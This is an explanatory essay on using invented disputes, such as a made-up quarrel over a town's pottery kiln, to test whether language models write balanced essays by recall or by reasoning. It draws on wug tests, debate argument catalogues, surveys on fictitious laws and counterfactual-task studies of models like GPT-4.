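# Balanced essays on invented disputes as a test of how language models produce opposing views

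## What is the test, and what is it meant to tell apart?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. People often ask these models for balanced essays, which set out two or more opposing positions on a question and make a case for each. Current models write fluent balanced essays on abortion, gun control and most other famous controversies. But these debates appear often in the text the models learned from, so a good essay may show little more than recall of existing arguments.

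One way around this is to ask for the same kind of essay on a dispute invented for the test, with parties, facts and a proposal that appear in no training text. The model then has no existing arguments about the dispute to repeat. If the essay gives each side sensible reasons based on the facts, the model probably worked out who would disagree and why. If the reasons would fit a different dispute equally well, it probably filled in a pattern, though either inference could be wrong.

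### How a model learns to give both sides

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, they feed it an enormous quantity of text (books, news articles, code, forum threads) and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Predicting well takes more than memorizing phrases. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. A program needs some way to multiply the numbers to continue this document correctly. In post-training, developers show the model conversations between a user and an assistant and reward the replies they prefer. This stage shapes how the model responds, including its habit of giving both sides.

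Both pre-training and post-training data contain political argument. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the open text collections used to train three models and sorted the documents by political leaning. On average, 5.4% of the pre-training documents leaned recognisably left or right, compared with 2.46% of the post-training documents. Even a small share can be a lot of text, since one of the collections is about four terabytes. The stances in the training text also correlated with the stances the models expressed, at 0.88 across eight policy issues such as migration and the welfare state. Eight issues is a small sample, and the correlation doesn't show how a stance gets from the text into an answer. Still, if models pick up stances from their training text, they probably pick up the arguments for them too.

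Companies train models to be even-handed. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has rewarded in training since early 2024. One is discussing different perspectives on topics such as abortion rights and gun control without taking sides. Anthropic also wants Claude to be able to describe each side's view in terms that side would accept. *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out the character the company is aiming for, makes balanced perspectives on controversial topics a default that a business can switch off, for example in a service for debate practice.

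Anthropic tested six leading models of late 2025 for even-handedness and found most of them very even-handed. It gave them 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair on one topic from two opposing political standpoints. One of the six, Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded whether the two answers matched in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Four models scored between 94% and 97%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Using GPT-5 as the grader on a smaller sample gave broadly similar results. These scores mostly measure symmetry. Two thin answers can match about as well as two rich ones, so a high score is consistent with almost any account of where the arguments came from.

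### Four ways to get the same essay

Suppose a model writes an excellent essay on gun control. At least four different processes could have produced it.

The simplest way for a model to produce opposing views is recall, which means reproducing arguments about a particular debate that were in its training data. Models can store large amounts of text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that two commercial models reproduced 77% and 70% of a famous novel on plain request, although most of the experiments recovered a tenth of a book or less. Searching an essay for copied sentences would miss a lot of recall. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports passages for which the chance of an exact copy was about zero, while the chance of a copy within five small edits was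 above 80%. A model can also reproduce an argument in entirely different words. When researchers ask for essays on real public debates, as in *Argument Collapse* (2026), the request also draws on the model's stored knowledge of the debate.

A template, by contrast, is a fixed pattern of moves or phrases that the model fills in with the names from whatever topic the user gives it. For example, the essay might say that supporters point to the benefits, critics worry about unintended consequences, and the way forward lies in balance. A template is hard to spot in an essay on gun control, because the model can fill it in with real content that it recalls.

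The model could also draw on stock arguments, which are general arguments that fit many disputes, such as "a ban creates a black market". People use many of these, and a model trained on their writing has presumably learned them. It would then need some way of choosing among them, but it wouldn't need to have seen the particular debate before.

Finally, the essay could come from a model of disagreement, meaning an internal representation of parties, interests and beliefs from which the program can work out positions for a new case. Marks and colleagues argue that prediction pushes a program towards such representations of people. Their example is a short story that a Claude model completed before any post-training. In the story, Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job. She doesn't know that David has been after the same job for months, and he gives her a lukewarm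 reference. In their view, writing this requires some representation of what Linda believes and what David wants.

They may well be right, but rival colleagues are common enough in fiction that the model could have reached the same ending by following a stock plot. As with the essay on gun control, the output is good, but we can't tell from it how the model produced it. Marks and colleagues mention the competing view that AI assistants are shallow systems that match inputs to training data, and they are unsure how complete their own account is. A shorter post on the same idea, Anthropic's *persona selection model*, adds that longer and heavier post-training might make future models less like the characters they learned to simulate in pre-training.

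### A quarrel over a kiln

A tester might invent a town called Sarnholt, which owns one pottery kiln and fires it for a day each week, in time for the Saturday market. The jar makers lose about a third of their big jars, which crack because the kiln cools too fast after a short firing. The cup makers don't have this problem, but they have shelves for only one week's cups. The council buys the firewood, most of which is spent heating cold brick. Somebody proposes firing the kiln for two days every second week instead. The tester would give the model these facts on a short sheet, leaving out who supports the plan and who opposes it.

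The language model can't be recalling a debate about Sarnholt's kiln, because there isn't one, but it could still borrow from other debates, such as old arguments over shop opening hours. If it is filling in a template, which works equally well for an invented topic, the two sides should be equally long and equally vague. If it is using stock arguments, the sides should be coherent: the plan saves public money, it hurts small traders, the losers deserve compensation. If it is using a model of disagreement, the sides should also be coherent, and the parties should divide where the facts divide them, with one group of potters against another instead of simply potters against the council.

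Two short passages, made up as illustrations and not taken from any experiment, show how far apart the results can be.

> *Illustration of a hollow essay.* The proposal to change Sarnholt's kiln schedule has divided the community. Supporters, including many jar makers, argue that it would improve efficiency and bring long-term benefits to the town. Critics, among them the cup makers, worry about unintended consequences and feel that the plan overlooks the needs of ordinary people. Both sides raise legitimate concerns. Any lasting solution will have to balance progress with respect for tradition.

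> *Illustration of a well-motivated essay.* The jar makers want the longer firing because a third of their big jars now crack as the kiln cools. The council also leans towards it, because it pays for the wood and the kiln would need heating from cold half as often. The cup makers stand to lose because they have shelves for only one week's cups. They would have to stop work every other week and would have fresh cups for only half the Saturdays. They might change their minds if the council spent some of its savings on shelves.

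Both passages put the jar makers on one side and the cup makers on the other, and both would pass for balanced. If the kiln were changed to a bus timetable and the potters to commuters and shopkeepers, every reason in the hollow passage would still apply. A reason that still applies after such a change is a portable reason, and an essay made only of portable reasons looks very much like it was written from a template. The reasons in the well-motivated passage depend on the facts of the dispute, so the cup makers would lose their objection if they had bigger shelves.

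It is much harder to tell stock arguments from a model of disagreement, and I doubt that any clean line exists to be found.

"The burden falls on small traders" is a stock argument. To use it well here, the model has to select it, apply it to the cup makers rather than the jar makers, and leave out the black-market argument, which has nothing to do with kilns. That takes some grasp of who has what to lose. A person who reasons carefully from the facts will also often arrive at a stock argument, because storage problems and broken goods are old troubles. The difference between using stock arguments and reasoning from the facts is therefore partly one of degree. Because the dispute is invented, the test rules out recall of that particular debate, and it is fairly good at exposing a bare template. But a coherent essay doesn't show how much the model relied on general arguments or how closely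 it fitted them to the case.

### The wug test

The method has a precursor in the study of children's language. In 1958 the psycholinguist Jean Berko tested whether young children have rules for forming words or only a store of words they have heard. *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* explains that real words can't settle this, because a child who says "witches" may have memorised it, whereas giving "gutches" as the plural of the made-up word "gutch" takes something more general. Berko showed picture cards to children between four and seven. One card had a bird-like creature called a "wug", and then two of them, and the child had to finish the sentence "There are two ...". "Wugs" was the answer given by 91% of the children.

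A less famous result of Berko's is the most relevant to invented disputes. When she asked children for the plural of "glass", 91% got it right, but only 36% did for "tass", a made-up word that follows the same pattern. Most of the others repeated "tass" unchanged, and with great conviction. A tester who asked only about "glass" would have credited these children with a rule they did not have. Similarly, a tester who asked only about gun control would overrate a model that writes well on that subject but emptily about the invented kiln dispute.

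A new item of the right form can distinguish a rule from a memorised list, because only the rule gives an answer for it. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) applies this to a language model by scoring nouns from its training separately from new ones, and finds that the model retrieves stored examples without making the higher-level generalisation.

The logic has a gap, though, because besides using a rule or a list, a speaker can treat a new word like the most similar old ones. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) gave made-up adjectives such as "pepulative" to GPT-J, an older open model, after checking that neither the adjectives nor the nouns formed from them occurred in its training text. The study compared how GPT-J chose between the endings "-ity" and "-ness" with how rule-based programs and programs that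 rely on similarity to stored examples did, and concluded that GPT-J generalises by analogy. Using made-up words ruled out recall of the word but not analogy, much as using an invented dispute does not rule out stock arguments.

Made-up items don't remove the effects of exposure to training data either. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested plurals of made-up words in several languages and found that accuracy was more closely related to the size of the language community than to the difficulty of the grammar. *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs* (2023) found that ChatGPT was biased towards real words, more strongly in languages with more training data. Similarly, an essay on the kiln might shift towards the arguments of a similar, well-known dispute, perhaps small business against government.

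A recent variant makes invented items more informative by controlling them more tightly. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) examines the choice between "a" and "an" using artificial inputs that differ only in the internal feature that should decide it. If the choice follows the feature, the model is using it. An essay test could do the same by changing only the size of the cup makers' shelves.

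Arguments are harder to mark than plurals. Berko made her answer key by giving the same cards to twelve adults, who mostly agreed with one another. Where they split, as between "heafs" and "heaves", she accepted both forms. Researchers still use people as the standard. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compared its models with 107 Spanish speakers on 15 made-up verbs. But twelve adults who read about Sarnholt's kiln would write twelve different essays, several of them good, and no list of accepted answers could cover them all. Failure is also easier to see in a plural. Any adult hears the mistake when a child who lacks the rule says "two tass", but a model with no representation of the dispute can still produce a grammatical, courteous and evenly divided essay.

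## How do people argue about an issue they have never heard of?

Those twelve adults would all remember other quarrels, perhaps over a shared laundry room or a bus route that the council cut, and they would probably use some of those memories. People often have to take a position on something new to them. Researchers have looked closely at this in competitive debating, where speakers may know very little about the topic, and in opinion polls that ask about a law that does not exist. In both situations people give coherent answers, and a good part of each answer comes from memory.

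### A debater's stock of arguments

Competitive debaters often get a topic they barely know, with only minutes to prepare and no books or internet. *Argument Invention from First Principles* (Bilu, Gera and colleagues, 2019) describes how they argue from "first principles" by keeping a stock of general arguments, polished in earlier debates, and looking for the ones that suit the new topic.

Bilu and colleagues, who worked at IBM, wanted to write such a bank down so that a computer could search it. For this they needed exact definitions. They define a motion, which is the debater's word for a proposal, as an action plus a topic. The action comes from a fixed list (ban, subsidise, legalise and so on) and the topic is the title of a Wikipedia article, so "ban" and "smoking" together make the motion "we should ban smoking". They then define a class of principled arguments as a pair:

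c = (A, M)

Each class pairs a set of arguments, A, with a set of motions, M, such that a debater could plausibly make every argument in A when debating any motion in M. For simplicity, each A holds only two short claims, one on each side of a theme. In the class on clean energy, one claim is that humanity must adopt clean energy to fight climate change, and the other is that ecological concerns put more strain on the economy. The motions include subsidising renewable energy and fighting global warming.

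Bilu and colleagues mostly looked for pairs of claims that people on both sides would accept. Few deny that climate change is a problem or that the move to clean energy costs money, but people disagree about which matters more. A program that found the right class for a topic would therefore have the outline of a balanced essay without any other information about it.

The hard part was choosing how general to make the classes. A pair of claims as broad as "the policy will work" and "the policy won't work" would suit almost any motion, while a very specific pair would suit hardly any. The team required each class to fit at least three motions that were not too similar. Two annotators wrote about 60 classes while looking at a list of 100 motions, and two of the researchers cut these to 37.

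Of the first 100 motions, 92 fitted at least one class, which isn't surprising because the annotators had seen those motions when they wrote the classes. A better test was the 589 further motions, of which 85% fitted at least one. Bilu and colleagues report that 87% of all 689 motions did, and that the average motion fitted about two classes. So 37 pairs of sentences are enough to say something on each side of most of the topics.

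Much of this reach comes from a few very broad classes, though. One pairs the claim that the current system works and a change could do harm with the claim that it is time to try something new. It fitted 211 motions, nearly a third of the total. Another, which fitted 207, is about whether to repair a flawed thing or get rid of it. A third is a template with a blank for the topic's name. For a motion to disband NATO, the two claims become "NATO works efficiently" and "NATO fails to achieve its goals", which anyone could write without knowing what NATO is.

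Bilu and colleagues also checked whether debaters use these claims. They took 184 recorded speeches on motions that fitted at least one class. Seven annotators received each speech as audio and text, together with the claims from the matching classes, and marked each claim as explicit, implicit or absent. They found at least one matching claim in 87% of the speeches. When the researchers left out the three most general classes, the figure fell to 62%. The drop suggests that many matches involved claims so broad that almost any speech would hint at them.

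Even the 62% depends on a lenient standard. Only 10% of the speeches stated a claim from the catalogue outright, and the remaining matches were implicit. An annotator who has just read that society should respect its traditions can probably find a hint of that claim in many speeches about public policy. The annotators were still selective, however. They also saw the claims for the opposite side, and marked them as present in only 5% of their judgements.

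The motions were also real controversies, so some of the speakers may have known a lot about them. The speeches show that general arguments are common in skilled debating, but not how much of a speech on a completely unfamiliar topic would consist of them. The share would probably be larger for speakers who knew less about the topic.

### Why the black market argument doesn't fit polygamy

Bilu and colleagues introduce their idea with the black market argument. If the state bans a product or service, people may buy it illegally, which is less safe and exposes them to criminals and exploitation. It may therefore be better to keep it legal and regulate it, even for those who dislike it. A debater can use this argument about organ sales or pornography, but it seems much less apt in a debate on whether to legalise polygamy or ban breastfeeding in public.

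The argument that a ban will drive a trade underground works only if there is something to sell, some buyers still want it after the ban, sellers can supply it secretly, and secrecy makes the trade more harmful. The sale of kidneys meets all of these conditions. A patient with failing kidneys still needs a new one after the law forbids the sale, a poor seller can still agree to a private payment, and a hidden operation is more dangerous than one in a licensed hospital.

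The black-market argument fails for polygamy because the law withholds a legal status that only the state can grant, so smugglers can't supply it. People may live in unofficial plural households, and some of those may be harmful, but that is a different argument and needs different evidence. The black-market argument also fails for breastfeeding, because a mother who can't feed her baby in the park will feed it somewhere else without buying anything.

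A speaker who used the black market argument for kidneys and dropped it for polygamy would therefore seem to know something about both. Bilu and colleagues describe the structure with a syllogism, an argument in which two premises lead to a conclusion. The first premise is the general claim from the class. The second explains why the motion belongs to that class, and the conclusion is that the motion should stand. In their example, humanity must embrace clean energy to fight climate change, solar energy is clean energy, so humanity must exploit solar energy further. They note that this isn't a strict logical proof, but most people would find it plausible.

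A speaker can take the first premise entirely from memory, but the second is about the case at hand and has to come from somewhere else. The second premise is trivial for solar energy but takes a sentence or two about patients and sellers for kidneys.

Choosing the right stock argument may not prove understanding, because fairly simple programs in the same paper could often do it. Bilu and colleagues built six such programs to match motions to classes. One used only the action, because a motion to subsidise something usually belongs with arguments about public money. Others compared the topic with already labelled topics, using statistics about which words occur near each other. The researchers combined the six programs and tested the result on motions held out from training. When they set the combined program to give an answer for about half of the motions, its top choice was right 86% of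 the time, or 75% without the three most general classes. Always guessing the most common class would have been right 30% of the time.

These programs probably had no representation of patients, sellers or hidden operations. They had learned that certain words go with certain arguments, and for many topics that was enough. A modern language model has learned far more of these associations. If it brings up black markets in an essay on banning an invented drug, we learn little about what it represents, because the words "ban" and "drug" would lead almost any program to that argument. Polygamy is a better case, because the word "legalise" suggests the argument even though the facts count against it.

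Some stock arguments don't work until a speaker supplies the facts. Bilu and colleagues wanted to include the argument that a policy will provoke a backlash that defeats its purpose. They couldn't phrase it properly for general use because the reason for the backlash depends on the policy.

The catalogue would also have limited value in Sarnholt. Its broad classes fit nearly any dispute, and here they would yield the arguments that the weekly firing works well enough or that it is time for a change. Because the council buys the firewood, the class on subsidies might suggest the argument that public money has better uses. None of the 37 classes concerns storage, so a debater could get the cup makers' objection only from the facts about the kiln.

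Ancient rhetoricians worked this way long before modern debaters. Cicero made *inventio*, the systematic search for arguments, the first of the five parts of rhetoric, and Aristotle had earlier listed 28 *topoi*, general patterns from which a speaker can build an argument. The *topoi* mostly concern how a conclusion follows from premises, whereas the IBM classes group arguments by theme. Roman students of rhetoric also practised on legal cases invented by their teachers, in an exercise called declamation. These cases had familiar, recurring characters, such as pirates, tyrants and disinherited sons.

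This tradition is also a reason to be careful about marking down general arguments. Bilu and colleagues point out that students of rhetoric have long held that a persuasive speaker starts with what the audience already accepts before moving to what is controversial. A good essay on the kiln might well open by saying that public money should not be wasted. That reason is portable, but the writer can tie it to the kiln by adding that most of the firewood goes on heating cold brick.

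### Opinions on laws that do not exist

Debaters train to argue about issues they have never heard of. Most people don't, but many will still give an opinion on an issue they can't know about.

The most famous example of people giving opinions on an invented issue is also the least reliable. In 1947 the market researcher Sam Gill reported that 70% of respondents had picked an opinion on the Metallic Metals Act, which he had made up. They had four answers to choose from, including that the act would be a good move for the United States and that it was fine for foreign countries but unnecessary at home, but "don't know" was not an option. Gill did not report how many people had answered or who they were, and some retellings give 60% instead of 70%. The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser later looked for documentation, found none, and concluded that the story was an anecdote.

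Later surveys found the same thing on a smaller scale. Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, reviews the early ones. In 1980 George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked local people about a nonexistent Public Affairs Act, and 33% took a side. In the same year Schuman and Presser asked a national sample about two real acts that almost nobody could have heard of, the Monetary Control Act and the Agricultural Trade Act, and between 26% and 31% gave an opinion.

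Both teams also tried offering a "no opinion" option before asking for a view, and the share who took a side fell from about a third to about a tenth. So roughly two thirds of these opinions seem to have depended on how the question was asked. Many people don't like to tell an interviewer that they have no idea, and will produce an opinion if the conversation seems to call for one. Politeness is a weaker explanation for the remaining tenth, since those people had just heard that it was fine to have no view.

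A request for a balanced essay is like a survey question with no "don't know" option. It presupposes that there are sides to describe, and a helpful assistant will usually describe some. When a model produces two sides on request, this is therefore weak evidence that it has found a disagreement in the facts, just as ticking "support" for the fictitious Public Affairs Act is weak evidence that a respondent has an opinion on it.

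### Flipping a coin or guessing the meaning

The surveys don't show how people arrived at their answers. They may have picked at random. The political scientist Philip Converse proposed this in the 1960s for surveys on real issues, and later writers call it the "mental coin flip".

Converse's evidence came from a survey of the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Smith explains that people's answers in one year only moderately predicted their answers two years later, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5. Yet the totals on each side barely moved, so any real changes of mind must have cancelled out almost perfectly. Answers four years apart were also typically about as closely related as answers two years apart, which is odd if opinions drift over time. Converse suggested that the public contained two groups, one with fixed opinions and one that answered at random.

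This gives a testable prediction. Anybody who switched sides between the first and second interviews must belong to the random group, because the others never switch. These switchers' second and third answers should therefore be unrelated. The data fitted this prediction almost perfectly on a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, and fairly closely on other questions. Other researchers objected that badly made questions could produce the same instability in people with stable opinions. Smith concludes that there is probably a continuum between having an attitude and having none.

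If people answer questions about obscure real issues as if flipping a coin, they should be even more likely to do so for invented ones. A lopsided result would not refute this, because Converse allowed for a biased coin. For example, some people agree with whatever they hear, which would raise support for any bill. Better evidence is whether people's answers on the invented law are related to their other opinions, because coin flips, even biased ones, would not be.

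Schuman and Presser found that people's views on obscure acts were related to their confidence in the government. Remarks during the interviews also showed that respondents had a definite issue in mind. Respondents make what Schuman and Presser call "an educated (though wrong) guess" about what the act is, and then give a reasonable opinion on what they have guessed. This imputed meaning account has largely replaced the coin-flip explanation of answers about invented laws.

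Smith distinguishes the imputed meaning account from two other explanations of why people answer. Respondents might confuse the invented act with a real one, which seems to be rare. They might also have no idea what the question means and answer at random to avoid admitting it, which is the coin flip explanation again. Smith thinks some people do this, so the imputed meaning account needn't apply to everyone.

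Smith also sets out the reasoning behind an imputed answer as a syllogism. The respondent supports programmes to curb inflation, believes the Monetary Control Act is one, and therefore supports the act. As in the solar energy example, the first premise is an opinion the person already had, and the second connects it to the case. Here the second premise is false, because the real act was about bank regulation. The respondent got that premise from the word "monetary" and perhaps the word "control".

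### Two invented British bills

In *Fictitious issues revisited* (2010), Sturgis and Smith report the fullest test outside the United States. They added questions to a face-to-face survey of the British public in August 2006. The survey company chose 210 parliamentary constituencies and interviewed ten people in one ward of each, matched to the population on age, sex, housing and work. Interviewers told half of the respondents that Parliament was considering a Monetary Control Bill and the other half that it was considering an Agricultural Trade Bill, neither of which existed. The answer card had a five-point scale from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", with a neutral midpoint. It did not list "don't know", but interviewers recorded that answer if someone gave it.

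In Britain, 15% took a side on the Monetary Control Bill and 11% on the Agricultural Trade Bill, well below the third of Americans who did. Sturgis and Smith doubt that this is simply because the British are more modest. Between a fifth and a quarter of people chose the neutral option, and many may have done so to avoid admitting they had never heard of the bill. This would make the British question more like the American version that offered "no opinion" first.

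Respondents who took a side supported the Monetary Control Bill by two to one and split evenly on the Agricultural Trade Bill. Schuman and Presser had found roughly the reverse, with a majority for the agricultural act and an even split on the monetary one. So the wording doesn't push everyone in the same direction, and people seem to interpret it through whatever is in the news where they live.

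The political differences support this. Labour voters were significantly more likely than others to support the Agricultural Trade Bill. Sturgis and Smith suggest that people connected it with aid and debt relief for poor countries, which were prominent in British politics at the time and more popular on the left. Labour voters were less likely than others to support the Monetary Control Bill, perhaps because its name suggested tighter public spending, but this difference was too small to rule out chance.

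The guess about foreign aid fits the pattern better than the possibility that Labour voters simply backed a bill they took to be the government's. Labour was in government in 2006, but on that explanation its voters should also have backed the Monetary Control Bill, and if anything they were less favourable towards it than other people. Sturgis and Smith call the foreign aid guess speculative, and they didn't ask respondents what they thought the bills were about.

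The researchers also found that people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on both bills. For the Agricultural Trade Bill, each step up the scale of interest raised the odds by about 150%. People who knew more about politics, as measured by a three-question quiz, were less likely to give an opinion, though this effect was clear only for the same bill. Interest had a stronger effect on the Agricultural Trade Bill when people had to state their interest first, presumably because they didn't want to admit to having no opinion just after claiming to follow politics.

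The interviewer then told anyone who answered "don't know" that the bill did not exist. The researchers chose not to tell those who had given an opinion, to avoid embarrassing them.

### Borrowing a side from a name

During Barack Obama's presidency, HuffPost and the polling company YouGov repeated the Public Affairs Act question online. They also asked people what they thought the act was about, which Sturgis and Smith had not done. Only 11% chose a limit on lavish fundraisers, the most popular of the three suggested meanings, and 64% said they were unsure. The imputed meaning account would predict some shared guesses, and there were a few, but most people apparently had no guess.

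When respondents were told only that "some people" wanted to repeal the act, 15% gave an opinion, and Republicans and Democrats hardly differed. Among those told that President Obama wanted to repeal it, 39% of Republicans disagreed, compared with 3% of Democrats. Among those told that Republicans in Congress wanted to repeal it, 28% of Democrats disagreed, compared with 4% of Republicans.

Very little of the division in these last figures comes from anything people believed about the Public Affairs Act. Someone who saw only the figures would take the act for a live controversy, with the expected people on each side and a wide gap between them. But respondents could pick a side because they knew whom they trusted and the question included a name. Reaching a coherent position this way takes even less effort than guessing what the law is about.

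A language model could do the same with an invented dispute. If the description mentions a trade union and an employer, the model can put them on opposite sides without considering the proposal, and it will often be right. In Sarnholt, this shortcut would probably lead the model to wrongly set the potters against the council.

### Are borrowed opinions worth anything?

People who know little about an issue can still have relevant reasons for their answers. *Nonattitudes* gives the minimum wage as an example. A believer in free markets could oppose an increase without knowing the current rate, because they object to having a minimum wage at all. Someone who wants to redistribute income could support the increase while knowing just as little.

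Smith then takes the example further by imagining a conservative who doesn't know what a minimum wage is but has heard that it is a socialist programme. This person also opposes the increase and gives the same answer on the form. Smith suggests it may be fair to say that this person has an attitude to government or public spending but none to the minimum wage.

Bishop later wrote a sceptical book about polling. One reply to it, *Is Public Opinion an Illusion?* (2007), argues that well-designed questions generally reveal something meaningful about what the public as a whole prefers, even on obscure issues. This is compatible with the imputed meaning account. If Labour voters supported the Agricultural Trade Bill because they favoured aid to poor countries, the survey did pick up a real preference about aid, but it would be a mistake to report it as an opinion on the bill.

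The same distinction applies to a balanced essay. An essay that borrows heavily may still contain real knowledge of what farmers, unions or taxpayers usually want, but the writer may not have connected that knowledge to the dispute at hand. The surveys could hardly test for this connection because they gave people only a title. A respondent who wanted to reason about the Monetary Control Bill had no facts about it and could only guess at the second premise of the syllogism.

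The description of Sarnholt does supply facts, so a reader can check whether an essay uses them. If the essay instead describes the town's potters protesting against council cuts, its author has probably argued about a familiar issue that a few words in the description brought to mind, as the British respondents seem to have done with the Agricultural Trade Bill.

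## What have altered versions of familiar tasks shown about recall and reasoning?

Since 2023, researchers have used altered versions of familiar tasks to look for recall in language models. They take a task that models do well, such as addition, and change the setting while keeping the reasoning the same. A model with a general method should do about as well as before. A large drop suggests that part of the earlier success came from recalling the usual version. Asking a model to write about an invented dispute applies the same idea to essays.

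### Adding in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built altered versions of eleven tasks, including arithmetic, programming, logic, chess and drawing. They describe each task as a function:

f_w : X → Y

"Reasoning or Reciting?" describes a task as a function that turns an input into an output under a set of conditions, called a world. For addition, the input is a pair of numbers and the default world is base 10, the ordinary way of writing numbers. Moving to base 9 changes many of the answers, but the method (add each column and carry) stays the same.

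Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, so a column carries at nine instead of ten. In the base 9 sum 27 + 35, the right-hand column adds up to twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1. The left-hand column is then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, which makes the answer 63, whereas someone who added in base 10 out of habit would write 62. Converted to base 10, the sum is 25 + 32 = 57, or six nines and three.

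GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 but 38.6% in base 9, even when prompted to think step by step.

A model could also fail because it missed the instruction about the new base. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check, a much simpler question whose answer also depends on the altered conditions. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one (30 comes after 28). GPT-4 got 90% of these right, so misunderstanding the instruction can explain only a small part of the drop.

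In the chess task, the researchers asked whether a four-move opening was legal, and in the altered version they swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, barely better than guessing, although it could say where the pieces now started. Its accuracy fell less in logic, from 98.8% to 82.7%, when the researchers rewrote each problem's premises to contradict common sense.

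Wu and colleagues suggest that the logic problems may have allowed a shortcut. If a problem about dogs is changed to be about headphones, a model can change the headphones back to dogs and solve the original. An invented dispute allows a similar shortcut if it closely resembles a familiar one.

### Harder or just less familiar?

Comparing a model's performance on a familiar task and an altered version is fair only if the altered version is no harder. Wu and colleagues tried to ensure this, but they admit that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. For example, base 11 needs one more digit than base 10, and sums in base 9 have slightly longer answers on average.

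Familiarity explains GPT-4's scores in other bases better than difficulty does. In the same study, the model scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, compared with 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11. Base 8 is no simpler than base 9, and both require carrying at a number other than ten. But programmers use bases 8 and 16, so these probably appear far more often in training text.

Results on longer numbers also suggest some memorization. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% on two-digit sums to 83% on four-digit sums in base 10, but from 39% to 15% in base 9. If the model always worked out its answers, extra digits would presumably reduce its accuracy about equally in both bases.

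GPT-4 was doing more than reciting, though. When the researchers put 16 worked examples in the prompt, its score on two-digit sums in base 9 rose to 88.4%. The examples couldn't supply the answers to a thousand other sums, so GPT-4 must have had some general ability to add that it hadn't shown when asked without them. Models that did better on the usual tasks also tended to do better on the altered ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum.

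The researchers did not test people on their tasks. They suppose that people would also slow down or make mistakes in an unfamiliar setting, but could cope given enough time.

### A quarrel over the alphabet

The best-known dispute about altered tasks, which involved human participants, began in 2023, when Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu of the University of California, Los Angeles, published a study of GPT-3 in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They gave the model several kinds of analogy problem, including letter-string puzzles. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, what should i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

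GPT-3 beat the average score of 57 undergraduates on most types of letter puzzle. Webb, Holyoak and Lu concluded that it had developed a general ability to reason by analogy and could apply it to new problems without training on them.

In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) objected that the problems might not have been new to GPT-3. Webb, Holyoak and Lu had told the journal's reviewers that several web pages discuss letter puzzles. Hodel and West therefore shuffled the alphabet, so that it began x y l k w b f z t n j r q a, and included it in the prompt. In this alphabet, w follows k and q follows r, so if x y l k becomes x y l w, then t n j r should become t n j q. They also made the puzzles less familiar by using jumps of two letters instead of one.

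With both changes, GPT-3 got less than 10% right on four of the six types of puzzle. On the other two, which involve deleting a repeated letter or putting letters in order, it did about as well as before. Hodel and West point out that these can be solved by rearranging or removing letters already in the puzzle, without taking a new one from the alphabet. The 121 students who tried the altered puzzles still did well, although Webb had expected people to find them much harder too.

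Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a more systematic version in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. Across all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, people got 75% of the puzzles right and GPT-4 got 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet became less familiar. GPT-4 could nearly always name the letter before or after a given one, so it seemed to understand the new order. Lewis and Mitchell took the models' drop in accuracy as evidence that they rely on similarity to their training data and lack the generality of human analogy-making.

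### Can a model reason if it can't count?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the altered puzzles also test counting. In their view, a solver has to work out each letter's position in the new alphabet, and language models were known to be bad at counting items in a list. A model might therefore understand the analogy and still give the wrong letter.

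To test this, they gave the puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run small programs. Without being told to, it used the programs to look up the positions of letters, and it scored about as well as people did. GPT-4 without this tool did much worse. With the tool, it did nearly as well on a second, newly shuffled alphabet, so it probably hadn't memorised Hodel and West's published puzzles.

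This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the right rule in an unfamiliar alphabet. It is weaker evidence that counting was the whole problem, because the researchers told GPT-4 without the tool to give only its answer, whereas GPT-4 with the tool usually wrote out its reasoning first. Writing out the reasoning may have helped by itself. Ten puzzles that required GPT-4 to extend a string with a jump of two do give the counting explanation some support. GPT-4 with the tool got nine of them wrong, and in those nine it hadn't used the tool to measure the jump.

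Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rejected the explanation. They argue that one doesn't need to know that b is the sixth letter of the shuffled alphabet, only which letter comes after it. They seem to be right for jumps of one letter, since GPT-4 could find the next letter when asked, but a jump of two comes closer to counting.

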